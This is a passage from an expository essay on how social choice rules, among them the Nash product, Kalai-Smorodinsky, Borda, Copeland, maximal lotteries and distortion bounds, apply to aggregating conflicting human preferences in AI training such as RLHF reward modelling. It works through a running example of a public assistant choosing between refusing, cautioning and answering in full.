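Suppose option X gives two people gains of (1, 6), while Y gives them (3, 2). Halving the second person's gains leaves all ratios unchanged and turns the pairs into (1, 3) and (3, 1). Anonymity makes these a tie, so X and Y must tie as well. The same step works for any two options with equal products. If X had a larger product, lowering one person's gain from X until the products were equal would produce a tie, so by strong Pareto the original X ranks higher.

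In *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal and Gan (2023) proved a version for any number of people and for policies, the rules by which an AI system chooses its actions. They measured each person's reward from zero, so zero serves as the fallback. They also compared the policy that maximises the product of people's rewards with the one that does most for the worst-off person. With *n* people, the first policy gives each person at least 1/*n* of what she would get from the second, so with a hundred people the guarantee is only 1 per cent.

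Suppose each citizen's fallback is the response she likes least, so that the first table shows her gains. Refusal gives 55 citizens no gain and a full answer gives 45 citizens none, so the product of gains is zero for both. The caution gives every citizen some gain, so it has the largest product of the three. If the assistant may choose at random, the product of expected gains is largest when it refuses 42.5 per cent of the time, gives the caution 12.7 per cent of the time and answers in full 44.8 per cent of the time. The expected utilities are then 0.45 for each citizen in the group of 45, 0.47 for each in the group of 35 and 0.31 for each in the group of 20.

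Under this rule, the lottery is better than choosing any one of the three responses for certain. A society that maximised expected utility could never rank the lottery first, because a lottery's expected utility can't exceed the utility of its best outcome. The Nash product therefore violates one of Harsanyi's assumptions, the one Diamond objected to.

The choice of fallback can determine the outcome. If the assistant refuses until the citizens agree on something else, it will go on refusing, because any change would make the 45 worse off. If it answers in full until they agree, any change would make the 35 worse off, and if it cautions, any change would make the 20 worse off. Using each citizen's worst response as the fallback avoids this deadlock, but no single response is everyone's worst, so this fallback could never happen. It also makes the result depend again on which responses are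 on the list. Adding D lowers the fallback for the 45 to −1 and changes the best sure option from a caution to a full answer.

The Nash product also weights people implicitly. The weights come from dividing each group's utilities by its utility from the lottery with the highest Nash product. This multiplies utilities by 2.2 for the group of 45, 2.1 for the group of 35 and 3.3 for the group of 20. On that scale, all three responses have the same total, 100. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an essay on the same problem for moral theories, calls this a collective normalisation because each person's scale depends on everyone else's preferences.

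Ignoring units is a mistake when the units are meaningful. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) gives the example of two people who want the same item, which one values at $100 and the other at $50. It seems reasonable to give it to the first person. But a rule that gives the same result however each person's utilities are rescaled has to treat them as if both valued it at $50.

### Kalai and Smorodinsky's alternative

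Nash's original theory had a different independence condition from Arrow's. The agreement must not change if other outcomes become unavailable. Suppose Alice and Bob divide 100 hours of computing time, each values every hour equally, and they get nothing if they disagree. Maximizing the Nash product gives them 50 hours each. If Bob turns out to have no use for more than 50 hours, the split stays the same, although he now gets all the time he can use and Alice gets half of what she could use.

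Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 that each person should get the same fraction of her largest possible gain. Alice can use all the hours and Bob at most half, so she would get two thirds of them and he would get one third. They replaced Nash's independence condition with the requirement that a person never lose when the range of possible agreements expands in her favour.

With each citizen's worst response again as the fallback, this solution gives a lottery that refuses 36.4 per cent of the time, answers in full 36.4 per cent and cautions 27.3 per cent. Every citizen gets an expected utility of 0.42. The lottery would be the same if the groups had 98, 1 and 1 members, whereas maximising the Nash product would shift the lottery towards the largest group.

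### Voting over policies

An AI system that acts over many steps may have far too many policies for anyone to rank. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, found a way to apply voting rules to them without a common scale:

1. They describe a policy by how often it leads to each combination of situation and action. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a *polytope*, a solid with flat faces.
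2. To find a person's value for a policy, they multiply each frequency by her reward for that combination and add up the results. The policies that she values equally therefore lie on a flat slice through the polytope.
3. They measure how highly she ranks a policy by the share of the polytope's volume that lies on the worse side of its slice. This is the chance that she would prefer the policy to one drawn at random. Rescaling her rewards doesn't change it.
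4. They then apply a voting rule, using these shares instead of places on a ballot.

For the public assistant, the polytope is a triangle with R, C and F at its corners, and every point in it is a lottery. Each of the 45 prefers a caution to 20 per cent of these lotteries.

Alamdari and colleagues adapt several rules. Under approval voting, each person approves every policy they rank above at least a given share of the others, such as 80 per cent, and the policy with the most approvals wins. The Borda count takes the share of other policies that each person ranks a policy above, and adds these shares up across people. Quantile fairness makes the lowest of these shares as high as possible. The table compares the results for the hundred citizens with those of the earlier rules. Several lotteries tie under approval voting, and the table shows the one with the highest range-normalised total.

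| Rule | R | C | F | Expected utility of the 45, 35 and 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative utilitarianism | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1, 0, 0 |
| Nash product | 42.5% | 12.7% | 44.8% | 0.45, 0.47, 0.31 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 36.4% | 27.3% | 36.4% | 0.42, 0.42, 0.42 |
| Approval (80%) | 0% | 42.3% | 57.7% | 0.08, 0.66, 0.65 |
| Borda by volume | 52.4% | 0% | 47.6% | 0.52, 0.48, 0.19 |
| Quantile fairness | 32.7% | 34.6% | 32.7% | 0.40, 0.40, 0.48 |

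The *proportional veto core* protects minorities by letting any *x* per cent of the people veto *x* per cent of the volume. Such a group can block a policy if its members all prefer more than 100 − *x* per cent of the volume to it. The 20 can therefore block the Borda lottery, since they prefer 91 per cent of all lotteries to it and need only a little over 80. Alamdari and colleagues show that there is always a policy no group can block, up to a small margin of error, and that an algorithm can find one efficiently.

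They also prove that there is always a policy that beats at least 1/*e*, or about 37 per cent, of the volume for every person. The polytope's centre of gravity is such a policy whatever people's preferences are, so their algorithm searches for a better one. The lottery in the last row of the table beats 54 per cent of the volume for everyone. Approval voting with a high threshold is computationally hard in the worst case, and how hard the Borda count is remains an open question. In practice, each voting rule took less than ten minutes on problems with 243 states, six actions and ten people.

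In those experiments, a system monitored five warehouses, one at a time, to prevent incidents. The researchers drew the scale of each simulated person's penalties at random and measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does equally well. When each of five people cared about a different warehouse, the index was 0.44 for the policy with the highest total, 0.29 for the one that favoured the worst-off, and 0.02 for both the Borda count and quantile fairness. With ten people who cared about random sets of warehouses, quantile fairness again had the lowest inequality, at 0.06, compared with 0.20 for the policy with the highest total.

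These results show that adding up rewards on arbitrary scales can be very unfair. The researchers didn't test relative utilitarianism, which would also have removed the random scales, so the results don't show that voting by volume is better. They also calculated the Gini index from returns on a scale from 0 to 1, so they assumed range normalisation when they measured fairness.

Volume also depends on how the designers list the actions. Suppose they list two wordings of the public assistant's refusal as separate actions, and each person values both wordings the same. The triangle becomes a solid with four corners, and more of its volume lies near refusal. Although nobody's preferences have changed, the share of the volume that a caution beats falls from 20 to 4 per cent for the 45 and rises from 20 to 36 per cent for the 35.

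Alamdari and colleagues say that their methods need better algorithms to handle more than thousands of people, states and actions, which is far short of the scale of a language model. Their methods also start from known rewards. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, treat the harder problem of first learning each group's rewards from comparisons and then maximising the total, the Nash product or the reward of the worst-off group. In their example, two equal groups each value their own favourite option at 1, the other group's favourite at 0 and a compromise at ½. All three options have the same total, but the compromise has the highest Nash product. Their guarantees assume that the system knows which group each comparison comes from and that people answer honestly.

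### Weights for heart transplants

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, averaged people's preferences to design a policy for allocating donor hearts. They recruited 26 people from academic communities and asked each to compare possible results of an allocation system, about 40 pairs on average. From the answers, they estimated how much weight each person gave to six objectives, and then averaged the weights:

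| Objective | Average weight |
|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor | 0.37 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 |
| Transplant rate within one year | 0.12 |
| Transplant rate for biologically disadvantaged patients | 0.10 |
| Transplant rate for socio-economically disadvantaged patients | 0.09 |
| Distance that hearts travel | 0.04 |

A person's comparisons reveal only the proportions between her six weights, because doubling all of them would leave every answer the same. Averaging different people's weights therefore requires a common scale, as the researchers note. Each respondent's weights in the table add up to 1, and the researchers also describe averaging weights whose squares add up to 1.

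The two scales can give quite different averages from the same answers. Suppose one respondent cares only about life years and another cares equally about all six objectives. If each person's weights add up to 1, life years get 58 per cent of the total weight. If the squares of each person's weights add up to 1 instead, the second respondent's weights are 0.41 each and add up to 2.45, so she has more influence, and the share of life years falls to 41 per cent.

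The researchers then trained a policy to maximise the averaged utility and simulated it on American data from April to December 2019. The policy reached 95 per cent of the utility that perfect foresight would have allowed, compared with 66 per cent for the current American policy. That comparison depends little on the scale, because the new policy did better on five of the six objectives and worse only on distance.

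A simple policy that gives each heart to the patient likely to gain the most life years reached 92 per cent. It did slightly better than the trained policy on life years and the overall transplant rate, but worse on distance and on both rates for disadvantaged patients, so the choice of scale could matter more in this comparison.

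## How training on human feedback combines people who disagree

The transplant researchers openly decided to average their respondents' weights. Developers who train a language model on human feedback also combine conflicting preferences, but the rule they use follows from how they fit the reward model and is rarely a deliberate choice.

### The voting rule inside the reward model

Suppose annotators from among the hundred citizens compare every pair of responses equally often, and each always picks the response she prefers. Let *P*(*y* ≻ *z*) be the share who pick *y* over *z*. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model means choosing the rewards *r* that minimise the loss

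−Σ *P*(*y* ≻ *z*) ln σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)),

where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*t*) and the sum covers every ordered pair of different responses. The loss is large when the model gives a low chance to a choice that annotators often make.

At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to each reward is zero. For response *y*, the derivative is the sum of σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)) − *P*(*y* ≻ *z*) over all other responses *z*, so

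Σ σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)) = Σ *P*(*y* ≻ *z*).

The right-hand side is the Borda score of *y* times the number of other responses. The left-hand side is the model's prediction of the same quantity, and it rises with *r*(*y*). If each response can have any reward, the response with the higher Borda score must therefore get the higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper on tournaments by Ernst Zermelo.

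Developers usually add a small penalty on large rewards, which keeps the rewards finite when one response wins every comparison. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) show in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that each response's actual average win rate then equals its predicted rate plus a small multiple of its reward. Ranking the responses by reward therefore still gives the Borda order.

For the hundred citizens, C wins 55 per cent of its comparisons with R and 65 per cent of those with F, so its shares add up to 1.2. The shares of R and F add up to 0.9 each, so R and F get equal rewards, which we can set to 0. The equation for C becomes 2σ(*r*(C)) = 1.2, which gives *r*(C) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405.

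This model gets every pair slightly wrong. It predicts that 60 per cent of citizens prefer C to R and 60 per cent prefer C to F. It also predicts an even split between R and F, but 55 per cent prefer F to R.

The caution has the highest reward but the lowest utilitarian total on the first table's scales. The reward model can't reflect that total, because a citizen who thinks C is barely better than F gives the same answer as one who thinks it is much better.

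The rewards also depend on which responses the annotators see. If nearly all of those responses were refusals, C and F would each win about 55 per cent of their comparisons and get almost the same reward, even though 65 of the hundred citizens prefer C to F.

Many developers collect several judgements of each pair of responses and keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, this turns the rule into *Copeland's*, which ranks responses by how many pairwise majorities they win. C ranks first with two wins, followed by F with one and R with none.

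The two rules can pick different winners. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two people rank the colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Red wins seven individual comparisons, blue six and green two, so ordinary reward fitting favours red. With majority labels, blue wins, because three of the five people prefer it to each of the other colours. Maura-Rivero and colleagues find the choice of red counterintuitive, but someone who values compromise could defend it, because nobody ranks red last and two of the five rank blue last.

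*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) likens training with reward models in general to Copeland's rule. That comparison fits when each label records the majority's choice, but the Borda result applies when each label records one annotator's choice.

### From rewards to behaviour

The next stage of training can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour. With the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, ideal training multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(*k* · *r*), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here *r* is the response's reward, and *k* is larger when the penalty is weaker.

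Suppose the assistant originally gives each response a third of the time. After training, it cautions 43 per cent of the time with *k* = 1 and 97 per cent of the time with *k* = 10, although the rewards are the same and 45 citizens still prefer a refusal to a caution. Researchers call this narrowing of responses *preference collapse*. The strength of the penalty affects how much the citizens' disagreement shows in the assistant's behaviour, but developers may set it for other reasons, such as keeping the text fluent.

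### Near-duplicate responses

Adding a near-duplicate option can change the reward model's ranking of the other options, as it can with the Borda count. Suppose the annotators also compare F′, the clumsier wording of the full answer that everyone ranks just below F. Fitting the rewards again, with R fixed at 0, gives 0.58 for F, 0.53 for C and −0.49 for F′. The assistant now learns to prefer the full answer to the caution, although no citizen has changed how she ranks the two.

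Procaccia and colleagues propose that adding a response very similar to an existing one should barely change the rewards of the other responses, and that the two similar responses should get nearly the same reward. They prove that standard reward fitting does not satisfy this condition.

Their fix weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. Responses in a crowded region therefore get small weights. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. If F and F′ each count as half a response, the caution narrowly regains the highest reward.

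Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method passes their test if annotators' preferences change only gradually as responses become less similar. They also tried it on answers to a single prompt, with language models as annotators. Adding near-copies changed the standard rewards much more than the weighted ones. The experiment illustrates the theorem but gives little indication of how the method would perform on a large set of human judgements.

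Developers must also decide how to measure similarity. A measure based on wording might rate "never climb without ropes" and "never climb with old ropes" as near-copies, though they give different advice. If the measure classifies a minority's favourite response as a variant of a popular one, weighting reduces the influence of comparisons that involve the minority's favourite.

### Rewards that contradict a unanimous preference

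The Borda result assumes that each response can have any reward. A real reward model computes rewards from features of the text, so changing one response's reward also changes the rewards of others. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) showed in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that such a model can violate unanimity even when developers fit it perfectly.

A version of their example needs only two features, detail and warnings. Two thirds of the annotators like both equally. The other third dislike detail and don't care about warnings.

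| Response | Detail | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 2 | 1 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 |
| Short | 0 | 0 |

The larger group ranks the responses long, medium, short, and the smaller group ranks them in reverse. If the reward is a weighted sum of detail and warnings, the best fit gives detail a weight of about 0.47 and warnings a weight of zero, because the Bradley-Terry loss in this case is lowest when the three rewards are equally spaced.

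Each response now has a near-copy. The copy of the short response has very slightly less detail, and the warning it adds slightly exceeds the detail it loses. The larger group gains more from the added warning than it loses from the missing detail, and the smaller group prefers less detail. Everyone therefore prefers the copy to the original, but the reward model ranks it lower because it scores responses only on detail.

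The unanimous comparison has little influence because the two responses it compares have almost the same features. Changing the feature weights hardly changes the difference between their rewards, but it does change the differences between the rewards of the long, medium and short responses, which people rank differently. Training therefore fits the weights to the disputed comparisons.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, proved that training can still violate unanimity with a more flexible reward model, either a polynomial of any fixed degree in the features or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width from two upwards and suitable limits on its parameters. Three voters are enough to produce a violation. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the same is true of deeper networks and of transformers, the kind of network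 behind today's language models. The proofs concern worst cases and do not show that violations are common.

Ge and colleagues propose a different rule. It considers only rankings that a weighted sum of features can produce and that respect unanimous preferences. Among these, it puts the response with the best Copeland score first, then fills each later place the same way. Developers would only need to estimate which preferences are unanimous and which response in each pair the majority prefers. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and that they weren't trying to outperform existing methods.

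Hollender and Kraiczy keep ordinary training but change the data. They represent each comparison as an arrow from one response to the other in the space of features. If the arrows point in all directions equally often and have equal lengths, a weighted sum fitted in the usual way always respects unanimity, provided at least two voters differ. In the example, the arrow between the short response and its copy would then be as long as the others and count as much.

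Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling each comparison, but covering all directions equally is harder. They might have to reweight the data or collect more, and a language model's feature space has thousands of dimensions. Even then, the fitted reward can contradict a consistent majority ranking. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is always a flaw. If one group's share of the votes rises from 49 to 51 per cent, a rule that follows the majority must switch entirely to that group's priorities, but a gradual change may be more sensible.

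### Cycles among responses

No set of rewards can reproduce a majority cycle. In the cycle among the three citizens, R beats C, C beats F and F beats R, each with two thirds of the votes. To predict these shares, a Bradley-Terry model would need a reward difference of ln 2, or 0.69, at each step. These differences would add up to 2.08, but they must add up to zero because the cycle ends at the response where it began. The best fit gives all three responses the same reward, so training on it wouldn't change the assistant's behaviour.

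*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often cycles occur. It assumes that each annotator's ranking of all the responses is random, with some rankings more likely than others. With three or more annotators, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

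The chance of a Condorcet winner also falls towards zero as the number of responses, *n*, grows. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* with three annotators, so a hundredfold increase in responses makes it about ten times smaller. With an even number of annotators, it shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*.

These results depend on the assumption that rankings are random. People who compare answers to a factual question mostly agree that correct answers are better than wrong ones. The hundred citizens' rankings follow a line from refusal to full answer, which rules out cycles. A single cycle among thousands of responses may also involve only poor ones that the model would rarely produce. The lack of a Condorcet winner is more serious, because a majority then prefers some other response to whichever one the developers choose.

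The features of a reward model determine which cycles in people's preferences it can detect. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) divides a reward model's avoidable error into two parts. One part comes from features that fail to distinguish responses about which people have different preferences. The other comes from preferences that no reward could match, even when the features distinguish the responses. Richer features reduce the first part but can increase the second, because they reveal more cycles.

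In the three-citizen cycle, suppose the features can't distinguish R from F. C beats one and loses to the other, so on average it ties with the two combined. Equal rewards therefore fit perfectly, and all the error is in the first part. If the features distinguish all three responses, equal rewards are still the best fit, but the same amount of error is now in the second part.

Dong and colleagues measured both parts of the error on synthetic data and on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgements of chatbot dialogues. As they increased the number of features, the first part fell and the second rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number. This doesn't imply that developers should limit the features, because a model can ignore additional ones. With enough data and an exact fit, adding features can't raise the total error, so an intermediate optimum has to come from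 something else, such as imperfect fitting or limits on the rewards.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed *Nash learning from human feedback*, which trains a network to predict how likely a person is to prefer one response to another for the same prompt, instead of assigning a reward to each response. They then treat training as a game between two policies, where each is trained to produce the response that people prefer. The solution is a policy that wins at least half the time on average against any opponent.

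For one prompt with a fixed list of responses and no penalty for drift, this policy is a maximal lottery. The public assistant would therefore always caution under the original rankings, and would randomize among all three responses when the preferences of the hundred form a cycle. Developers normally keep the penalty and apply it to both policies, which gives the game exactly one solution.

Liu and colleagues prove that without a penalty the solution mixes several responses exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. In that case, it mixes at least three if there are no ties. They describe this as a way to preserve minority preferences, because fully optimising against a reward model tends to produce one response whether or not majority preferences form a cycle.

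But the protection is accidental, because it depends on whether majorities form a cycle, not on the size of the minority. If the assistant could only refuse or answer in full, the 55 who prefer a full answer would get it every time. The original profile has no cycle either, so the 45 who want a refusal and the 35 who want a full answer would always get a caution.

Nash learning also takes more computation. Comparing eight responses takes eight evaluations with a reward model but 28 with a network that judges pairs. The policy also needs opponents throughout training, and a good opponent has to improve along with it.

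Swamy and colleagues simplify the procedure by having one model play both sides. The model produces several responses, a judge compares them, and each response's reward is its share of wins. This reward is a Borda score against the model's own current responses, so it changes as the model learns. When preferences form a cycle, cautions win while the model mostly answers in full, and refusals win once it mostly cautions. No single response keeps the highest score, so the reward doesn't consistently push the model toward one.

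Near-duplicates cause less trouble with maximal lotteries, but Halpern and colleagues note that they can still change the lottery, whereas exact copies never affect it in any important way.

### Keeping groups apart

Developers can preserve some disagreement with a single reward by training the assistant less strongly to maximise it. If the assistant starts by refusing half the time and answering in full half the time, a reward fitted to those two responses with *k* = 1 makes it answer in full 55 per cent of the time and refuse 45 per cent, which matches the citizens' preferences. This match depends on using the Bradley-Terry formula with two responses that start out equally likely.

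Other methods fit a separate reward model for each group of annotators with similar preferences. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty et al., 2024) then trains the policy to maximize the lowest expected reward among the groups. If the groups' rewards were the utilities in the first table, the result would be the Kalai-Smorodinsky lottery from the previous section, which gives every citizen an expected utility of 0.42.

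However, this objective compares the levels of different groups' rewards, which annotators' choices don't reveal. Adding 1 to all the rewards of the 45 leaves the predictions of their reward model unchanged, but no response then leaves them the worst-off group. The assistant would then never refuse, and would answer in full 57 per cent of the time and caution 43 per cent. The size of a group's rewards is just as uncertain, because it reflects how consistently the group's members choose as well as how much they care. If they never disagree, only the penalty on large rewards keeps their rewards finite. Developers who use a max-min objective therefore need a common scale, such as 0 to 1 for every group.

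Four of the authors of the Halpern survey proposed another method in 2025, in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*. They fit a small ensemble of reward models whose combined choices match the observed shares for each pair, without first sorting annotators into groups. Three models with weights of 45, 35 and 20 per cent would reproduce the citizens' shares exactly. The difficulty is that other ensembles would too:

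| Ranking | The citizens | Another population with the same shares |
|---|---|---|
| R, C, F | 45 | 10 |
| F, C, R | 35 | 0 |
| C, F, R | 20 | 55 |
| R, F, C | 0 | 35 |

In both columns, 55 people prefer C to R, 65 prefer C to F and 55 prefer F to R. But 35 people in the first column rank a full answer (F) first, and nobody in the second does. An ensemble can therefore match the amount of disagreement about each pair and still get people's full rankings wrong. To tell the two populations apart, developers must record which comparisons came from the same annotator. Those records would show that 45 people in the first column prefer both R to C and C to F, compared with 10 in the second.

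Developers must still decide how the assistant should use an ensemble. The assistant could show several answers, look for a statement that all the models rate well, or pick a model at random for each conversation. It could also use the model that best matches the current user, so that a climber gets a full answer and a citizen from the 45 gets a refusal.

Personalisation works best when an answer affects only the person who asked. If the 45 object to full answers because they worry about other people's accidents, refusing to answer their own questions doesn't address their concern. Halpern and colleagues also mention calls to limit personalisation, because it can narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe.

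### Choosing written principles

Public votes can also help choose the written principles for constitutional AI. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about a thousand Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the exercise, which used Polis, an online platform that groups participants by how they vote.

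The organisers favoured statements with high *group-aware consensus*, a score that multiplies the estimated shares of each group that agree. With two groups, a statement supported by 60 per cent of each scores 0.36. A statement supported by 95 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other scores 0.285, although its average support is higher if the groups are equal in size. Like the Nash product, the score penalises outcomes that leave one side with little. It also gives a small group as much influence as a large one, so the result depends on how the software divides people into groups.

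The researchers then merged similar statements, rewrote them as principles and trained a model on them. It showed less bias than a model trained on Anthropic's own principles on tests covering nine social dimensions, and did about as well in language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. The comparison covers the whole process, including the researchers' editing, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the voting rule.

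In 2025, OpenAI asked more than a thousand people in various countries to rank possible answers to contentious prompts. It then compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The company reported broad agreement and changed the document in some places where participants disagreed with it. OpenAI's staff decided which disagreements justified a change, so the public's role was advisory.

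A list of principles still needs a rule for when they conflict. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle as a voter that prefers whichever response follows it better. If developers fit one reward to these votes, they again use a rule like Borda's, with principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness in place of people. Unanimity matters more here because three principles agree about a pair of responses far more often than a thousand annotators do. A reward model that violates unanimity could favour a response that is both less helpful and more toxic than the alternative.

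## How much welfare is lost when only comparisons are seen

When annotators never err, fitting one reward to their comparisons makes the public assistant choose the caution, which has the lowest utilitarian total on the first table's scales. *Distortion* measures how much welfare such a choice can lose. For a single profile, the ratio is the highest total that any option achieves divided by the total of the option the rule picks. Refusal has the highest total, 45, and the caution has 36, so the ratio is 45/36, or 1.25. A rule's distortion is the largest ratio it can produce on any profile, so a rule that always picked the option with the highest total would have a distortion of 1.

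The definition assumes that utilities have a true common scale, which is not available to the rule, and a meaningful zero. The zero matters because adding 1 to everybody's utilities would change the ratio from 45/36, or 1.25, to 145/136, or about 1.07.

Someone who doubts that such a scale exists can still use distortion as a test of robustness. Halpern and colleagues define it as the largest factor by which the chosen option's welfare could fall short of the best option's, across all utilities between 0 and 1 that could have produced the observed answers. The bound therefore holds for whichever of those scales somebody later defends.

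Suppose the operators know only the hundred rankings and put every citizen's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. A refusal then totals exactly 45. An option can be worth almost anything between 0 and 1 to a person who ranks it second, so the caution's total lies between 20 and 100 and the full answer's between 35 and 55.

| Choice | Worst case | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| R | 45, while C has nearly 100 | 2.22 |
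| C | Just over 20, while F has nearly 55 | 2.75 |
| F | Just over 35, while C has nearly 100 | 2.86 |
| R 20.5%, C 46%, F 33.5% | Three cases tie | 1.49 |

The caution is the Condorcet winner, but refusal is the safest single response. The lottery in the last row is safer still, because no scale makes all three of its responses bad at once.

### Why rankings lose so much

In one example, thirty people form three groups of ten. Each group has a different favourite response, worth 1 to each of its members, and everybody ranks a fourth response, C, second. C beats each of the others by twenty votes to ten and also wins the Borda count. The rankings are the same whether C is worth almost 1 to each person or only 0.01. C's total is close to 30 in the first case and 0.3 in the second, where each favourite has a total of at least 10. The best favourite's total is then at least 33 times C's, and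 this ratio grows without limit as C's value shrinks towards zero.

Picking one group's favourite is safer, since its total is at least 10 and no total can exceed 30. This guarantee weakens as the number of groups and favourites grows, because each favourite then has a smaller share of first places. Tossing a coin between C and one favourite keeps the ratio at 2 or below in this example, however many groups there are.

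Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, review the general results for *m* options. Every deterministic rule has a distortion of at least order *m*². Plurality achieves that order, but the Borda count and every rule that always picks the Condorcet winner have infinite distortion. Randomised rules can do better, but their distortion is still at least order √*m*.

The *m*² result assumes that each person's utilities add up to 1. The plurality winner gets at least 1/*m* of the first places, and each person's favourite is worth at least 1/*m* to them. The winner's average utility is therefore at least 1/*m*². If each person's utilities are instead scaled to run from 0 to 1, a favourite is always worth 1, and plurality's distortion is at most *m*. The normalisation therefore affects the size of the guarantee as well as the winner.

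Gölz and colleagues regard these results as a drawback of the classical framework, because it recommends plurality, which few social choice theorists like. With a language model, the number of possible responses, *m*, is so large that even a bound of √*m* guarantees almost nothing.

### Preferences that come from distances

The bounds no longer grow with the number of options if people and options are points in a space and everyone prefers nearer options. A good rule then keeps the total distance from people to the chosen option low.

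Suppose a hundred people divide equally between options X and Y, which are two miles apart, and the rule breaks the tie in favour of X. Y's fifty supporters may live at Y, while X's fifty supporters live just on X's side of the midpoint. The total distance from people to the chosen option is then about 150 miles, compared with about 50 if the rule had chosen Y, a ratio of 3. If the rule broke the tie in favour of Y instead, swapping the two groups' positions would give the same ratio, so no deterministic rule can guarantee a ratio below 3. A coin toss gives an average total of about 100 miles, a ratio of 2.

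Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah proved in 2020 that a deterministic rule using only rankings can achieve a distortion of 3 for any number of options. In 2024, Charikar and colleagues gave a randomised rule with a distortion below 2.753.

The assumption about distances is restrictive. If one citizen is happy with both a refusal and a full answer, both must be close to her, and therefore close to each other. Then nobody who is happy with a refusal can be very unhappy with a full answer. In reality, the 45 may dislike full answers intensely even if that one citizen is happy with both.

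### What people's mistakes reveal

Gölz and colleagues drop the distances and assume that people answer noisily. Each person has utilities between 0 and 1 and prefers *x* to *y* with probability σ(β(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*))), where σ is the logistic function and β is the *choice precision*. The weaker a person's preference, the more often they pick the option they like less, so the rate of such mistakes gives information about strength of preference that a ranking omits.

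With β = 5, a citizen from the 45 picks a refusal over a caution 98 per cent of the time, but a caution over a full answer only 73 per cent of the time. The noise changes the results for the whole population:

| Comparison | Share if nobody errs | Share with β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| C over R | 55% | 46.3% |
| C over F | 65% | 52.6% |
| F over R | 55% | 52.7% |

The caution now loses to the refusal, because the 35 prefer the caution only weakly and often report the opposite. If annotators see each pair equally often, the Borda scores are 50.5 for R, 50.1 for F and 49.4 for C, the same order as the utilitarian totals. A model trained by RLHF without a limit on drift from the original model would always refuse, which is the best choice on these scales.

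Majorities now form a cycle, so Nash learning would choose among the responses at random, refusing 29 per cent of the time, cautioning 30 per cent and answering in full 42 per cent. This gives a total of 41.5 and a ratio of 1.08. RLHF does better here, although Nash learning has the stronger worst-case guarantee.

The improvement depends on an interpersonal comparison inside the model. Everyone has the same β, so an equal rate of mistakes means an equally strong preference. If the 35 instead answer more carefully, with β = 10 and the same utilities, the caution has the highest Borda score, at 51.7 against 50.5 for the full answer and 47.8 for the refusal. We cannot tell from the data whether people are more careful or care more, and a sceptic has no more reason to accept equal β than equal ranges.

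### Populations that give the same answers

Even with a common β and unlimited data, comparisons may not identify the best response. The proof by Gölz and colleagues uses two groups. With β = 5, about 20 of every 100 people value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 80 value the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.1.

The 20 people nearly always choose the special response. The other 80 choose it 38 per cent of the time, because they care so little. It therefore wins half its comparisons, and the ordinary responses also win half of theirs against each other. Yet the special response gives a total welfare of about 20, compared with about 8 for each ordinary one.

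If each person answers only one question, every answer looks like the toss of a fair coin, and nothing indicates which response is special. With many responses, a rule has almost no chance of guessing it. As the 0.1 shrinks, and the first group shrinks with it to keep the votes even, the ratio of the totals rises towards

(β/2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

which is 2.53 for β = 5. No rule can guarantee a smaller distortion from one comparison per person when the number of options is large.

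The loss occurs because the logistic curve bends. A utility gap of 1 raises the chance that a person chooses the option she prefers by much less than ten times as much as a gap of 0.1 does, so many mild preferences can offset a few strong ones. Caragiannis and Procaccia noticed in 2011 that a different kind of noise would avoid this loss. If each person's utilities add up to 1 and she votes for a single option with a probability equal to its utility, the expected number of votes for each option equals its utilitarian total.

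### Bounding the curve with straight lines

Gölz and colleagues limit the damage by enclosing the curve between straight lines. Its slope is steepest at zero, where it equals *L* = 1/4. The line from the middle of the curve to its value at β has the smaller slope ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β, which is 0.099 for β = 5. If *x* is better than *y* for someone, the curve lies below the steep line, and if *x* is worse, it lies below the shallow one. Since utilities are never negative, both cases give

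chance of preferring *x* to *y* − 1/2 ≤ β(*L* · *u*(*x*) − ℓ · *u*(*y*)).

Both sides can be averaged over the population, which replaces each person's utilities with average utilities.

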